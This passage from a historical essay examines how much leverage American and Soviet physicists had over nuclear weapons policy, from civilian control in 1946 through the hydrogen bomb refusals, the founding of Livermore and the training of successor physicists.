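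Two facts suggest that the scientists won more because of their public standing than because they were scarce. The most sought-after men had accepted the bill that lost, while the opposition came largely from the two sites where Szilard's petition had circulated. These opponents were also no harder to replace in early 1946 than in July 1945, when an official could file away their appeal without acting on it. After Hiroshima, they could speak publicly to an undecided Congress about a weapon that frightened voters.

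The scientists' scarcity probably helped them indirectly. Fermi said the issue in the dispute was not that scientists "will not work for the government" but that they could not. Legislators could also see the laboratories losing staff. But I know of no evidence that a threatened boycott decided any vote.

The boldest threat reported in TIME's *The Atomic Age* was that scientists would break the Army's security rules and force a showdown. They would have used their information as leverage, rather than their labour.

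Their victory was also partial. Congress added severe secrecy rules and a committee through which the military could press its views on the AEC. Civilian control determined who would own the laboratories and the bombs, but the president still decided whether to use a bomb.

### Physicists under Stalin

Soviet physicists could neither emigrate nor safely refuse, so any leverage they had came from how badly the state needed their work. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, got the Soviet authorities to outlaw genetics as a bourgeois science. Officials then prepared a national conference for March 1949 to condemn "idealist" physics, chiefly the accepted interpretations of relativity and quantum mechanics, but the conference never took place.

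David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives the best-known explanation for why the planned physics conference was cancelled, in two versions. In one, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics really were idealist. Kurchatov answered that if the state rejected them, it would have to give up the bomb too. In the other, leading physicists asked Beria to stop the conference. He took the request to Stalin, who agreed and remarked that they could always shoot the physicists later.

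The timing fits, since the first Soviet test came five months later, on 29 August 1949. But the accounts differ, and they rest on what participants and their acquaintances recalled long afterwards, not on a 1949 order giving the reason. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov has questioned the story. The organisers had also argued for months about what the conference should conclude, and ideological attacks on physicists went on into the early 1950s. The bomb probably gave physicists some protection that geneticists lacked, but the evidence that it stopped the conference is suggestive at best. Even if the story is true, the physicists won freedom to do their work but no say over the weapon.

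Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to get a say in how the weapons were used. In 1958 he persuaded Kurchatov to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume nuclear tests, and Khrushchev refused. When Sakharov objected to another round of tests in 1961, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and told him to leave politics to the politicians.

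In 1962 Sakharov tried to prevent a large test that he considered technically useless and expected to kill people through fallout. As he recalled in *Sakharov Speaks* (1974), he telephoned the minister in charge the day before and threatened to resign. The minister replied that nobody was holding Sakharov by the throat, and the test went ahead. By then the Soviet Union had a second weapons laboratory, so his departure would not have stopped the programme. He did not resign, and he worked on weapons until the authorities removed him in 1968.

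Sakharov had more success with a suggestion later in 1962, when he urged the minister to revive the idea of a treaty banning all tests except those underground. This avoided the dispute over how to detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in August 1963, and Sakharov thought his initiative might have helped.

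## Refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

Sakharov threatened to resign but stayed. Twelve years earlier, several leading physicists in the United States had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, although Los Alamos badly wanted them. President Truman had already ordered the work, and the laboratory exploded its first hydrogen device less than three years after his order. It is hard to say how far the refusals slowed the programme, because it also had shortages that they did not cause.

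### Advice against a crash programme

Until the autumn of 1949, hardly anyone worked on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Edward Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949: one for eight months, one for one month and himself for about two. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 changed that. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, called for an effort on the scale of the one that had built the first atomic bombs. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, both physicists at Berkeley, told Senator McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee what to do.

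Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and none of them supported an all-out effort. Some of their reasons were technical. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) pointed out that nobody could tell whether a design worked without building and exploding it, and that the Super might do no more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Yet the members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Their main objection was that designers could make a hydrogen bomb as powerful as they liked by adding cheap fuel, and that no one could use such a bomb on military targets alone.

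Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as well with atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States would probably detect any foreign test. Galison and Bernstein read this as a middle course, which would have let the United States build the bomb if the Soviets did.

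During the meeting, Rabi predicted that the government would go ahead anyway and said the only question was who would be willing to join in. In their report, the members wrote about genocide and world opinion but did not mention that physicists might refuse to do the work.

### Truman's decision

In November the AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that one such bomb would obliterate 100 square miles or more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. Truman referred the question to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but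 rejected his advice, and asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that the AEC would continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A poll found 73 per cent of Americans in favour and 18 per cent against. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his worry about Congress and the public, and his trust in Acheson. They doubt that the physicists on either side determined the outcome.

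When the advisory committee heard the news that afternoon, some members asked whether they should resign, and Lilienthal urged them not to. Three days later, twelve prominent physicists, including Bethe, asked the United States to pledge never to use the weapon first, but the government did not. After Truman watched Bethe, Oppenheimer and Einstein discuss the bomb on television, he told Lilienthal that the country needed men with great intellects but also had to balance them with other kinds of people.

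The timing also weakened the opponents. In November Truman had barred government employees and scientific advisers from speaking publicly about the Super, so most of the people Los Alamos would need heard little about the dispute until it was nearly over. Some opponents preferred secrecy, including Bethe, who feared that a public controversy would push the Soviets into a race. The physicists who refused therefore did so one at a time, after Truman had announced his decision and could no longer easily withdraw it.

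### The theorists who stayed away

Nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, so the programme needed theorists before it needed engineers. At the end of 1949 Los Alamos had only 22 full-time theorists. In early 1950 Teller toured American universities to recruit more. He said he was shocked by how coldly younger colleagues received him, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*.

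Teller had most wanted to recruit Bethe, who had led the wartime theoretical division. In October 1949 Bethe was seriously considering returning to Los Alamos full time. He then talked at length with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, they would not want to preserve the world that remained. On 14 February 1950 Bethe wrote to Bradbury, the Los Alamos director, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" and that he would take no part in discussions of it. He added that he might change his mind if war broke out.

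Others turned the laboratory down or were reluctant to come. In late March, Bradbury reported that Richard Feynman, who had worked on the wartime bomb, was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come "as things stand now", but Bradbury thought he might if Conant, the university's president, told him it was appropriate.

On 27 March Bradbury cabled Brigadier General James McCormack, an AEC official, asking the AEC to tell scientists the real state of the project. He believed more would come if they knew it needed science rather than engineering. He also complained that the members of the advisory committee had a responsibility not to be "neutral or apathetic", whatever they felt personally. He asked whether someone could persuade Oppenheimer to help interview candidates at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

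Schwinger's case shows how much one senior figure's attitude could matter. If enough younger physicists took their cue from Conant and Oppenheimer, those two could restrict the supply of theorists without asking anyone to refuse. Contemporaries disagreed about whether Oppenheimer did more than keep quiet. Bradbury called him neutral, while Frederic de Hoffmann, a protégé of Teller's, said Oppenheimer had discouraged enthusiasm "very effectively". But Oppenheimer also encouraged John Wheeler's plan for a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton, which suggests he was not organising a boycott.

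Only some of the scientists who refused did so for reasons of conscience. Many young physicists told Teller that they wanted nothing to do with secrecy, loyalty programmes, security clearances and the FBI, and universities were reluctant to release their best people. John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, thought that many good scientists found weapons of mass destruction repugnant but would build them once they believed national defence required it. If he was right, officials could win those scientists over without changing the policy.

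Meanwhile Bradbury made up for missing experience with more people and longer hours. The laboratory lengthened its working week from 40 hours to 48 and planned to hire several hundred people, many of them with new doctorates. Teller complained that a dozen good scientists could be worth as much to the project as the other 400. Bradbury agreed that he could use "a Bethe or two", but pointed out that "they don't come by the dozen". One recruit was Kenneth Ford, a Princeton graduate student on leave. In *Comments and Selected Documents related to the book Building the H Bomb*, he recalls that the weapon went from dubious to certain during his time on the team, from mid-1950 to late 1952.

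The shortage also slowed work on other weapons. Bradbury warned in March 1950 that if Los Alamos gave priority to the Super, it would make much less progress on fission bombs. In September the advisory committee noted "with regret" that this was happening.

### Project Matterhorn B

Wheeler, a Princeton theorist who had taught Feynman, was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked him to join, and at first he did not want to go either. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. Wheeler moved to Los Alamos in March 1950.

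A year later he was dismayed by how few theorists had followed. "I have decided to take the work to the men", he wrote to Lawrence in April 1951. The AEC gave Princeton a contract for a group that would calculate whether particular bomb designs could work. The group, called Project Matterhorn B (for "bomb"), moved into its own building in May. The mathematician John von Neumann and the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer joined it. Graduate students could work there without leaving their university.

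The plan for a group at Princeton removed one reason for staying away, the remoteness of Los Alamos. In March 1951 Wheeler wrote to Feynman, the man he most wanted, that he put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more, and that Feynman would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman declined. Bradbury had opposed the Princeton project because he feared it would weaken Los Alamos, and the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, thought Wheeler was abandoning the laboratory. But the Princeton group produced calculations that the bomb's designers used in 1952.

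### Why the holdouts came round

The Korean War began in June 1950, and Chinese troops entered it in large numbers five months later. Bethe, who had told Bradbury that war might change his mind, now reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, though he still hoped the weapon would prove impossible. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil in October 1949, worked on the calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950.

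A spy case had less effect on the holdouts than officials expected. In early 1950 it emerged that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Strauss planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession, which he believed would "straighten Bethe out". According to Galison and Bernstein, the case did not change the views of Bethe, Oppenheimer or Conant. It influenced Truman more, and on 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for producing the hydrogen bomb, before anyone knew whether it could work.

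Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did more to end the resistance when they proposed a new design in March 1951. It looked practical, whereas the old one had looked close to hopeless. In June the advisory committee, the AEC's commissioners and the laboratory's leading scientists met in Princeton and unanimously backed it. Nobody raised the moral objections of October 1949. Oppenheimer explained in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Bethe had always said he might work on the bomb if the Soviets seemed likely to get it first, and he now took it for granted that they could. Even Rabi, Fermi's co-author in 1949, consulted for Matterhorn.

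Galison and Bernstein warn against describing the hydrogen bomb debate as one between "two unchanging camps", a version they trace to heavy reliance on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing. In September 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton had all advised against developing the bomb. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. Seventeen months later Fermi was urging work on it. Compton and Lawrence also became supporters, and Lawrence was one of its leading advocates in 1949. Teller was the most consistent of the main participants.

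The scientists' positions on weapons work tended to shift with events such as Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control, the Soviet test and Korea. The government had little need to bargain with those who refused, because it could expect the next crisis to bring some of them back.

Advisers were easier to replace than theorists. Strauss complained in 1951 that relying on Oppenheimer was like giving a campaign to a commander who did not want to fight. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or Lee DuBridge, another signer of the majority statement, when their terms ended in the summer of 1952. Two years later the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance.

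### How much delay the refusals caused

In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that refusal could not prevent the hydrogen bomb if it was possible: "All that we can do is to retard its completion by some years." He meant this as a reason to go ahead. Ulam thought it conceited to suppose that something could not be done because you would not do it yourself. In 1954 Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given the Super his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the United States would have had the bomb about four years sooner.

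Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, told the same hearing that he did not think there had been any delay, because in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow. His evidence is strongest on the obstacles that had nothing to do with recruitment:

- The design was wrong. Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, concluded that every important point of the 1946 plan had turned out to be mistaken. Ulam and one assistant discovered the first serious error in 1950, and that summer Fermi and Ulam found that the main fuel probably would not keep burning.
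- The old design needed far too much tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors have to make. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of the dissertation that also describes the staff shortage, puts the likely output of the Hanford reactors at a few hundred grams in a few years, and even that would have meant sacrificing fission bombs. Dean told Congress in November 1950 that one hydrogen bomb might cost 100 to 150 ordinary ones.
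- The computers were too slow. Los Alamos had almost finished preparing a full calculation of the old design by December 1949, but adequate machines arrived only in mid-1952, according to Bethe (1982), in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954.

More theorists could not have supplied the tritium that the old hydrogen bomb design needed, a problem the new design avoided. But they might have found the errors in the old design sooner. Ulam's check of that design needed very few people, so either the shortage of theorists did not delay the check, or the laboratory could have made it years earlier if a few more able theorists had been free.

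Bethe also argued that nobody could have hurried the new design, because it came from a series of accidents, including an idea that Ulam had while working on fission bombs. Teller said that it grew naturally out of earlier work and that more effort would have produced it sooner. As Galison and Bernstein observe, Teller's critics were thus praising his genius while he played it down. Both men had a stake in the answer. Bethe wrote his memorandum to rebut the charge that the programme had been slow, and he had been one of those who stayed away. Even if the design did depend on accidents, more people working on the problem would have had more chances of a lucky one.

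The refusals of 1950 could plausibly have delayed the hydrogen bomb by some months, and a year is close to the maximum. Truman gave his order on 31 January 1950, and Teller and Ulam reported their idea on 9 March 1951. Even if every holdout had joined at once and the idea had come immediately, the programme would have gained a little over 13 months. Bethe maintained that the work after March 1951 went as fast as it could. The laboratory had to redesign part of the device in March 1952, with just enough time left for a test in November, so a test on the earlier date that Teller wanted would probably have failed. Teller's figure of four years also includes the exodus of 1945 and 1946, when most people left for ordinary reasons.

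Even a few months' delay could have given opponents of the Super time to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union, but the government never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer recommended against holding the first full-scale test, so that the two countries could still try to ban the weapon. The recommendation found no support in Washington. Truman then tried to postpone the test until after the presidential election, and gave up when AEC advisers concluded that even a short delay would be too wasteful.

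## Livermore, the second weapons laboratory

By the autumn of 1952, when Truman tried to postpone the hydrogen bomb test, the AEC had opened a second weapons laboratory on a former naval air station at Livermore, California. Until then the government had depended on Los Alamos to design its bombs and to judge which bombs were possible. Carson Mark, who ran theoretical physics there from 1947 to 1973, recalled in Los Alamos Science (1983) that for the AEC's first four or five years, officials and members of Congress knew very little about the subject and either asked for the laboratory's plans or accepted them. His colleague Louis Rosen remembered that instructions from Washington often repeated what Los Alamos had proposed.

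Bradbury himself had begun to reduce this dependence. In November 1946 he suggested moving routine bomb production elsewhere, partly to spread the necessary skills and partly so that an accident at Los Alamos would do the country less harm. Richard Baker, who worked on plutonium there, guessed that at least five years passed after the war before anyone could build an atomic bomb at another site. Design stayed at Los Alamos until Teller, who thought Bradbury was neglecting the hydrogen bomb, began looking for another laboratory to develop it.

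### Teller's campaign

In the spring of 1951 Teller offered to stay at Los Alamos if Bradbury put him in charge of a separate hydrogen bomb division. Bradbury wrote to the AEC that most of the staff would rather see Teller remain in Chicago, where he had a university post, than rearrange the laboratory to his liking. The historian Gregg Herken quotes the letter in the notes for chapter fourteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Teller also sent the AEC's chairman, Dean, a 13-page plan for a new laboratory with 50 scientists, preferably in Boulder, Colorado. Fermi remarked that Teller understood very little of the work of turning a brilliant idea into a finished weapon.

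In September Bradbury gave the hydrogen bomb programme to Marshall Holloway, with whom Teller had often clashed, and Teller resigned a week later. He told Strauss in 1956 that one of his strongest reasons for leaving was that he "could not decently argue for a second laboratory while staying at Los Alamos".

The GAC, which had advised against a crash programme in 1949, rejected Teller's proposal for a second laboratory in December 1951. Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting for Dean left out that discussion. Dean also opposed the laboratory. Commissioner Thomas Murray, who favoured it, accused Dean of claiming that Bradbury would resign if it went ahead. Murray then asked Bradbury, who denied threatening to resign. If Dean did use the argument, he must have thought that losing the director of Los Alamos would still worry people in Washington.

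Teller found more support in Congress and the Pentagon. Senator McMahon, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, had already got the Senate to pass a non-binding resolution calling for an all-out effort on atomic weapons. The Air Force wanted hydrogen bombs for its long-range bombers and resented Oppenheimer's part in a study that favoured small battlefield weapons for the defence of Europe. Tom Ramos, in Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab*, writes that the Air Force cut off Oppenheimer's access to its secrets and regarded Los Alamos as guilty by association. The Air Force also tried to set up a weapons laboratory near Chicago with the University of Illinois, although its lawyers had not settled whether it could legally run one.

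Historians often attribute the AEC's change of mind to a briefing that Teller gave Defense Secretary Robert Lovett in March 1952. Ramos credits David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who had put Teller on the Air Force's science board and helped arrange the meeting. Teller then briefed a subcommittee of the National Security Council that included Dean. A senior defence official asked for a second laboratory, Acheson supported him, and Dean gave way. Dean wrote in his diary that "Teller has end-runned it again" and that the officials above him did not know what it was all about.

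The campaigners complained mainly that the hydrogen bomb was coming too slowly, and the armed services also feared that Los Alamos could not meet all their demands at once. The campaigners wanted to move part of the work out of the reach of advisers who had opposed it, and a second laboratory would do that whatever its founders intended. They were not trying to protect the government against a strike by its physicists.

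### A site and a team already in place

Pressure from the Pentagon forced the AEC to act. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, used the archives to explain why the AEC chose Livermore. Hacker was the laboratory's historian, but he gives Teller, its most famous founder, a smaller part than the traditional account does.

In December 1951 Murray, disappointed by the GAC's refusal, flew to Berkeley and asked Ernest Lawrence to start a second laboratory. Lawrence already had a site. Just over a week after Truman's order of January 1950, the AEC had approved his plan for a particle accelerator that would make tritium and plutonium. The prototype, 60 feet long and 60 feet across, was too big for Berkeley, so Lawrence put it on the empty air station 40 miles away. It never ran without trouble. Prospectors soon found plenty of uranium in the American West, which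 removed much of the reason for building the accelerator, and the AEC cancelled the programme in August 1952. Lawrence thought the failed project had saved the new laboratory a year or two.

He also had a team. In February 1950 Herbert York, who had finished his doctorate under Lawrence the year before, heard that the hydrogen bomb programme was short of staff. He and a colleague, Hugh Bradner, flew to Los Alamos and took on an experiment for Operation Greenhouse, a series of tests in the Pacific in 1951. One of the tests, code-named George, was meant to show that a fission explosion could ignite fusion fuel. The Berkeley group had to work out the temperature of the burning fuel from its X-rays, using detectors that the explosion would destroy in a fraction of a second. Fifty-four of the Berkeley laboratory's scientists and technicians worked on the experiment, which succeeded completely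 on 9 May 1951. The shortage at Los Alamos, made worse by the refusals of 1950, had brought a group of young physicists into weapons work.

The group broke up after the test, but officials remembered it. Dean and Oppenheimer, the two leading opponents of a second laboratory, testified in 1954 that they had changed their minds, partly because the group's members could staff a laboratory that already existed. Dean called them "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows". Both men had a reason to describe their change of mind as a response to a better plan rather than as giving in to the Pentagon. But York also wrote later that expanding Berkeley's work at Livermore would clearly cost much less at first than building a new laboratory somewhere else, and that a small group could start at once. The AEC would probably have gone on refusing without the political pressure, but it also needed Lawrence's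 site and team to avoid starting from nothing or watching the Air Force try to build a laboratory.

On 27 May 1952 the commissioners decided to ask the University of California, which ran both Los Alamos and Lawrence's laboratory, to test instruments and components for the hydrogen bomb programme. The university accepted a month later. Teller had agreed to come to Livermore, but he thought this supporting role was a charade to keep the Pentagon happy. He wanted a clear right to design hydrogen bombs and threatened to quit. Lawrence talked him out of leaving, and Dean gave him what he wanted. In September, though, Dean still thought the AEC could not write the laboratory a specific charter.

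Teller had also walked out of Los Alamos, but that had not made Bradbury change the programme there. Physics and History points out that by 1952 Teller had admirers in the Pentagon whom Dean did not want to antagonise. Dean could have found another physicist for Livermore more easily than he could have explained Teller's departure to the Air Force. Teller's threat therefore worked because he had allies, and we can infer little from it about how hard he was to replace as a designer.

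### Growing through failure

York, who led the new laboratory from the start, first planned for as few as 81 people. He had learned from Lawrence to start small. York recalled that Lawrence did not think a laboratory's leaders had to be well known already, and expected "a group of bright young men" with reasonable support to end up in the right place. Two years earlier, Bradbury had been trying to recruit Feynman and Schwinger. Lawrence's method avoided having to persuade famous physicists, but the people it relied on were inexperienced.

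York also thought about people who were reluctant to build bombs. His early planning notes included research on fusion as an energy source, which he considered important in itself but also "a drawing card" for staff whom weapons work alone might not attract. Livermore began this research soon after it opened.

The laboratory opened on 2 September 1952 and grew quickly, according to Hacker and *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (Science & Technology Review, 1998).

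| Date | Livermore staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| September 1952 | 123, about 50 of them still in Berkeley | $600,000 (planned) |
| September 1954 | well over 1,000 | $14 million |
| 1958 | 3,000 | $55 million |
| 1961 | about 4,000 | $78 million |

At first Livermore was tiny compared with Los Alamos, for which the university expected an annual budget of $41 million in 1952. Livermore's first tests, in Nevada in 1953, "fizzled", and so did a hydrogen device at Bikini in 1954. Bradbury wrote that year that three Livermore experiments had failed under Teller's direction because the work was not detailed, patient or accurate enough. He was defending his own laboratory against a magazine article that gave Teller most of the credit for the hydrogen bomb, but some of Livermore's designers seem to have shared his doubts about Teller's approach. After the failure at Bikini, Harold Brown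 and John Foster, two of Livermore's young leaders, told their colleagues in a manifesto that they were abandoning the line of research Teller had set, according to Physics and History's *Harold Brown and the Linda* (2020). Teller wanted Brown to test another device much like the one that had failed, but Brown chose not to. The AEC had set up the laboratory largely to satisfy Teller, and within two years its younger designers were overruling him.

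Livermore produced its first successful fission designs in 1955 and its first successful hydrogen designs in 1956. The Navy did not give it a major assignment, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, until June 1957. A rich government with an experienced laboratory to support the newcomers therefore needed about three years to build a second staff that could design a working bomb, and nearly five to trust that staff with an important one. So Los Alamos was hard to replace for longer than the nine years between the two laboratories' openings, and its designers were close to indispensable until at least 1955.

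### The hydrogen bomb without Livermore

Los Alamos designed Mike, the first full test of a hydrogen device, and fired it on 1 November 1952, when Livermore had been open for two months. The state therefore did not get its hydrogen bomb by going around its reluctant scientists and hiring enthusiasts elsewhere. Bradbury told reporters in 1954 that Teller had "nothing to do with the Mike shot" (transcript reprinted in Meade 2018, *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*). He was talking about the device itself, since its principle came from the idea that Teller and Ulam had put forward in March 1951. Once the idea existed, Los Alamos could turn it into a working device without Teller. Los Alamos also designed and produced the first four types of hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry, and tested three of them in 1954.

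According to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, newspapers nevertheless credited Livermore with Mike, which annoyed people at Los Alamos so much that they were gleeful when Livermore's first tests failed. Washington Monthly makes a similar mistake when it reports that historians think competition between the two laboratories gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. Los Alamos had lengthened its working week in March 1950, a year before Teller sent Dean his plan. The prospect of a rival could still have hurried Los Alamos before Livermore opened, but Truman's order and the fear of a Soviet bomb are enough to explain the pace.

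Los Alamos grew too, from 35 senior theorists in 1950 to about 60 in 1954, by Bradbury's count. By the time Livermore could design a working bomb, the government had replaced the physicists who left in 1945 and 1946 with several times as many, mostly by enlarging Los Alamos.

### Two laboratories and one paymaster

Suppose the weapons programme is worth 100 to the government with the Los Alamos staff at work, and only 10 if they all leave and nobody else can design a bomb. If the staff care only about how the weapons are used, they could get the government to give up any use it values at less than 90. If a second laboratory could do the work on its own, leaving a programme worth 80, that limit falls to 20. The two staffs could restore the old limit by refusing together, but that was never likely. Most of Livermore's people had joined after Truman's order and knew what the laboratory was for,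 and its best-known scientist had left Los Alamos because he thought it was doing too little on the hydrogen bomb.

A second laboratory also gave scientists another place to work. A designer who fell out with Bradbury, as Teller had, no longer had to give up weapons work. In principle, competition for staff should have improved the terms both laboratories offered.

In practice the two laboratories were hardly rival bidders. The AEC paid for both, and the University of California managed them. According to Ramos, Dean's worries about the effect on Los Alamos also led to an unwritten obligation that Livermore not compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce materials, and that it avoid duplicating Los Alamos's designs. The heads of the two laboratories could also settle matters between themselves. In December 1958, a few weeks after the United States paused its nuclear tests, the senior staffs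 met, and Bradbury and Teller (by then Livermore's director) reported to the AEC that they had agreed on changes in which laboratory would work on which weapons.

As an alternative employer, the second laboratory was worth least to scientists who might have wanted to limit the bomb's use. A physicist who objected to hydrogen bombs gained nothing from a second place to build them, since the same president would decide what to do with them. Where the second laboratory did give scientists a better outside option, it could raise their pay but would leave them less surplus to trade for a say over use. The new laboratory therefore had two opposing effects on scientists' pay and conditions, and neither clearly outweighed the other, but both weakened their say over use.

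### Competing for customers

The rivalry clearly changed the relationship between the laboratories and the armed services. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine-launched missile, which would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any comparable weapon. The Navy accepted the first 16 Polaris warheads in July 1960, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol that November. The Air Force still relied heavily on Los Alamos for bombs, but it gave Livermore more and more of the warheads for its long-range missiles. By the end of the 1960s most of the warheads in the American strategic stockpile were Livermore designs. In the 1970s Los Alamos got the warhead for Trident, the next generation of submarine missile.

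With two capable design staffs, a service that disliked one laboratory's answer could go to the other. A laboratory that was slow to take up a weapon on principle risked losing the assignment and perhaps the money that came with it, so its managers had a reason to promise more. Sybil Francis, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the two laboratories, has argued that their rivalry drove innovation in weapons as much as competition with the Soviet Union did, according to Philosophy of Science Portal's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011). That claim is hard to test because the Soviet threat and the rivalry existed at the same time, and the services would have paid for smaller warheads anyway. But the Polaris promise illustrates it well.

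Francis's thesis, *Warhead politics*, identifies four things that shaped what the laboratories did: military demand, the informal rule against duplication, support for competition in Congress, and Livermore's position as the second laboratory. The support in Congress is a reason to doubt that the government simply played one supplier off against the other. Livermore's budget kept rising after its early tests failed, and it rose again during the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, when nobody could be sure that testing would resume. With support in Congress, Livermore did not have to win every contest. Its leaders also had influence. York, for example, left in 1958 to become the Defense Department's first director of research and engineering. But the government had no reason to fear that these leaders would refuse the work, and their influence did not depend on threatening to refuse.

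The rivalry also gave officials a second opinion. Los Alamos had been able to tell Washington what was possible because nobody else knew. Mark says this ended in the mid-1950s because the AEC's staff had grown and officials had become more familiar with the subject. He does not mention Livermore, though its first successful designs came at about the same time. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson points out that rivalry lets outsiders learn about each laboratory's faults. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore's scientists reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88, a Trident missile warhead, and advised against building it because they thought it was unsafe, but Washington Monthly reports that they were mistaken.

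## How bomb knowledge spread and successors were trained

Livermore's first designers could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but their first bombs still failed, partly because they had deliberately tried something different. The episode shows a weakness in premise 3, which says that the physicists became less scarce as knowledge of the bomb spread and new laboratories trained successors. Different kinds of knowledge spread at different rates. Published facts spread within a few years, and trained physicists over about two decades. Hands-on skill in designing and building weapons hardly spread at all, because each new country and laboratory had to recreate most of it.

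### Published facts

Hiroshima made public the most useful fact about the atomic bomb, that it could be built. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending what the Americans were spending. The Soviet Union then moved from modest research to an all-out effort. Britain's 1952 test similarly weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's 1964 test showed developing countries that they did not have to be highly industrialised first.

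In 1945 the US government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of its bomb project. The publication alarmed the more cautious British. Smyth disclosed that the Americans had produced two bomb materials, so a later programme could save a great deal by starting with only one. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union much of what Smyth left out, including a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb.

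Four more countries had tested atomic bombs by 1964, and all four went on to test hydrogen bombs. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Country | Weapon programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 |

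Every newcomer took longer to reach its first atomic test than the United States had, despite knowing the bomb would work. The step from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb was easier to repeat, and only France took longer to make it than the United States. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By 1970, only five countries had tested a bomb.

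The spread of the bomb abroad weakened American scientists' bargaining power by raising what their government stood to lose if it did as they asked. It did not supply anyone to replace them. The Soviet test of 1949, for example, made the neglected hydrogen bomb urgent within months.

### Trained people

American universities trained the new physicists. In the 1930s the number of physics doctorates they awarded each year was growing at a rate that would double it in 18 years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, according to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). It stayed at about 500 for most of the 1950s, by Harmon's count in *Physics PhDs whence whither when*. It then rose to a peak of 1,600 at the start of the 1970s, according to Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*. The number of institutions awarding the degree grew from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960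 and 148 in 1970. American universities awarded 24,000 physics doctorates in all between 1945 and 1975.

The government paid for much of the training of new physicists. In an MIT lecture, Kaiser (2020) cited the historian Paul Forman's finding that military agencies, including the AEC, funded 96 per cent of basic physics research at American universities in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. That money supported nearly all the country's physics graduate students.

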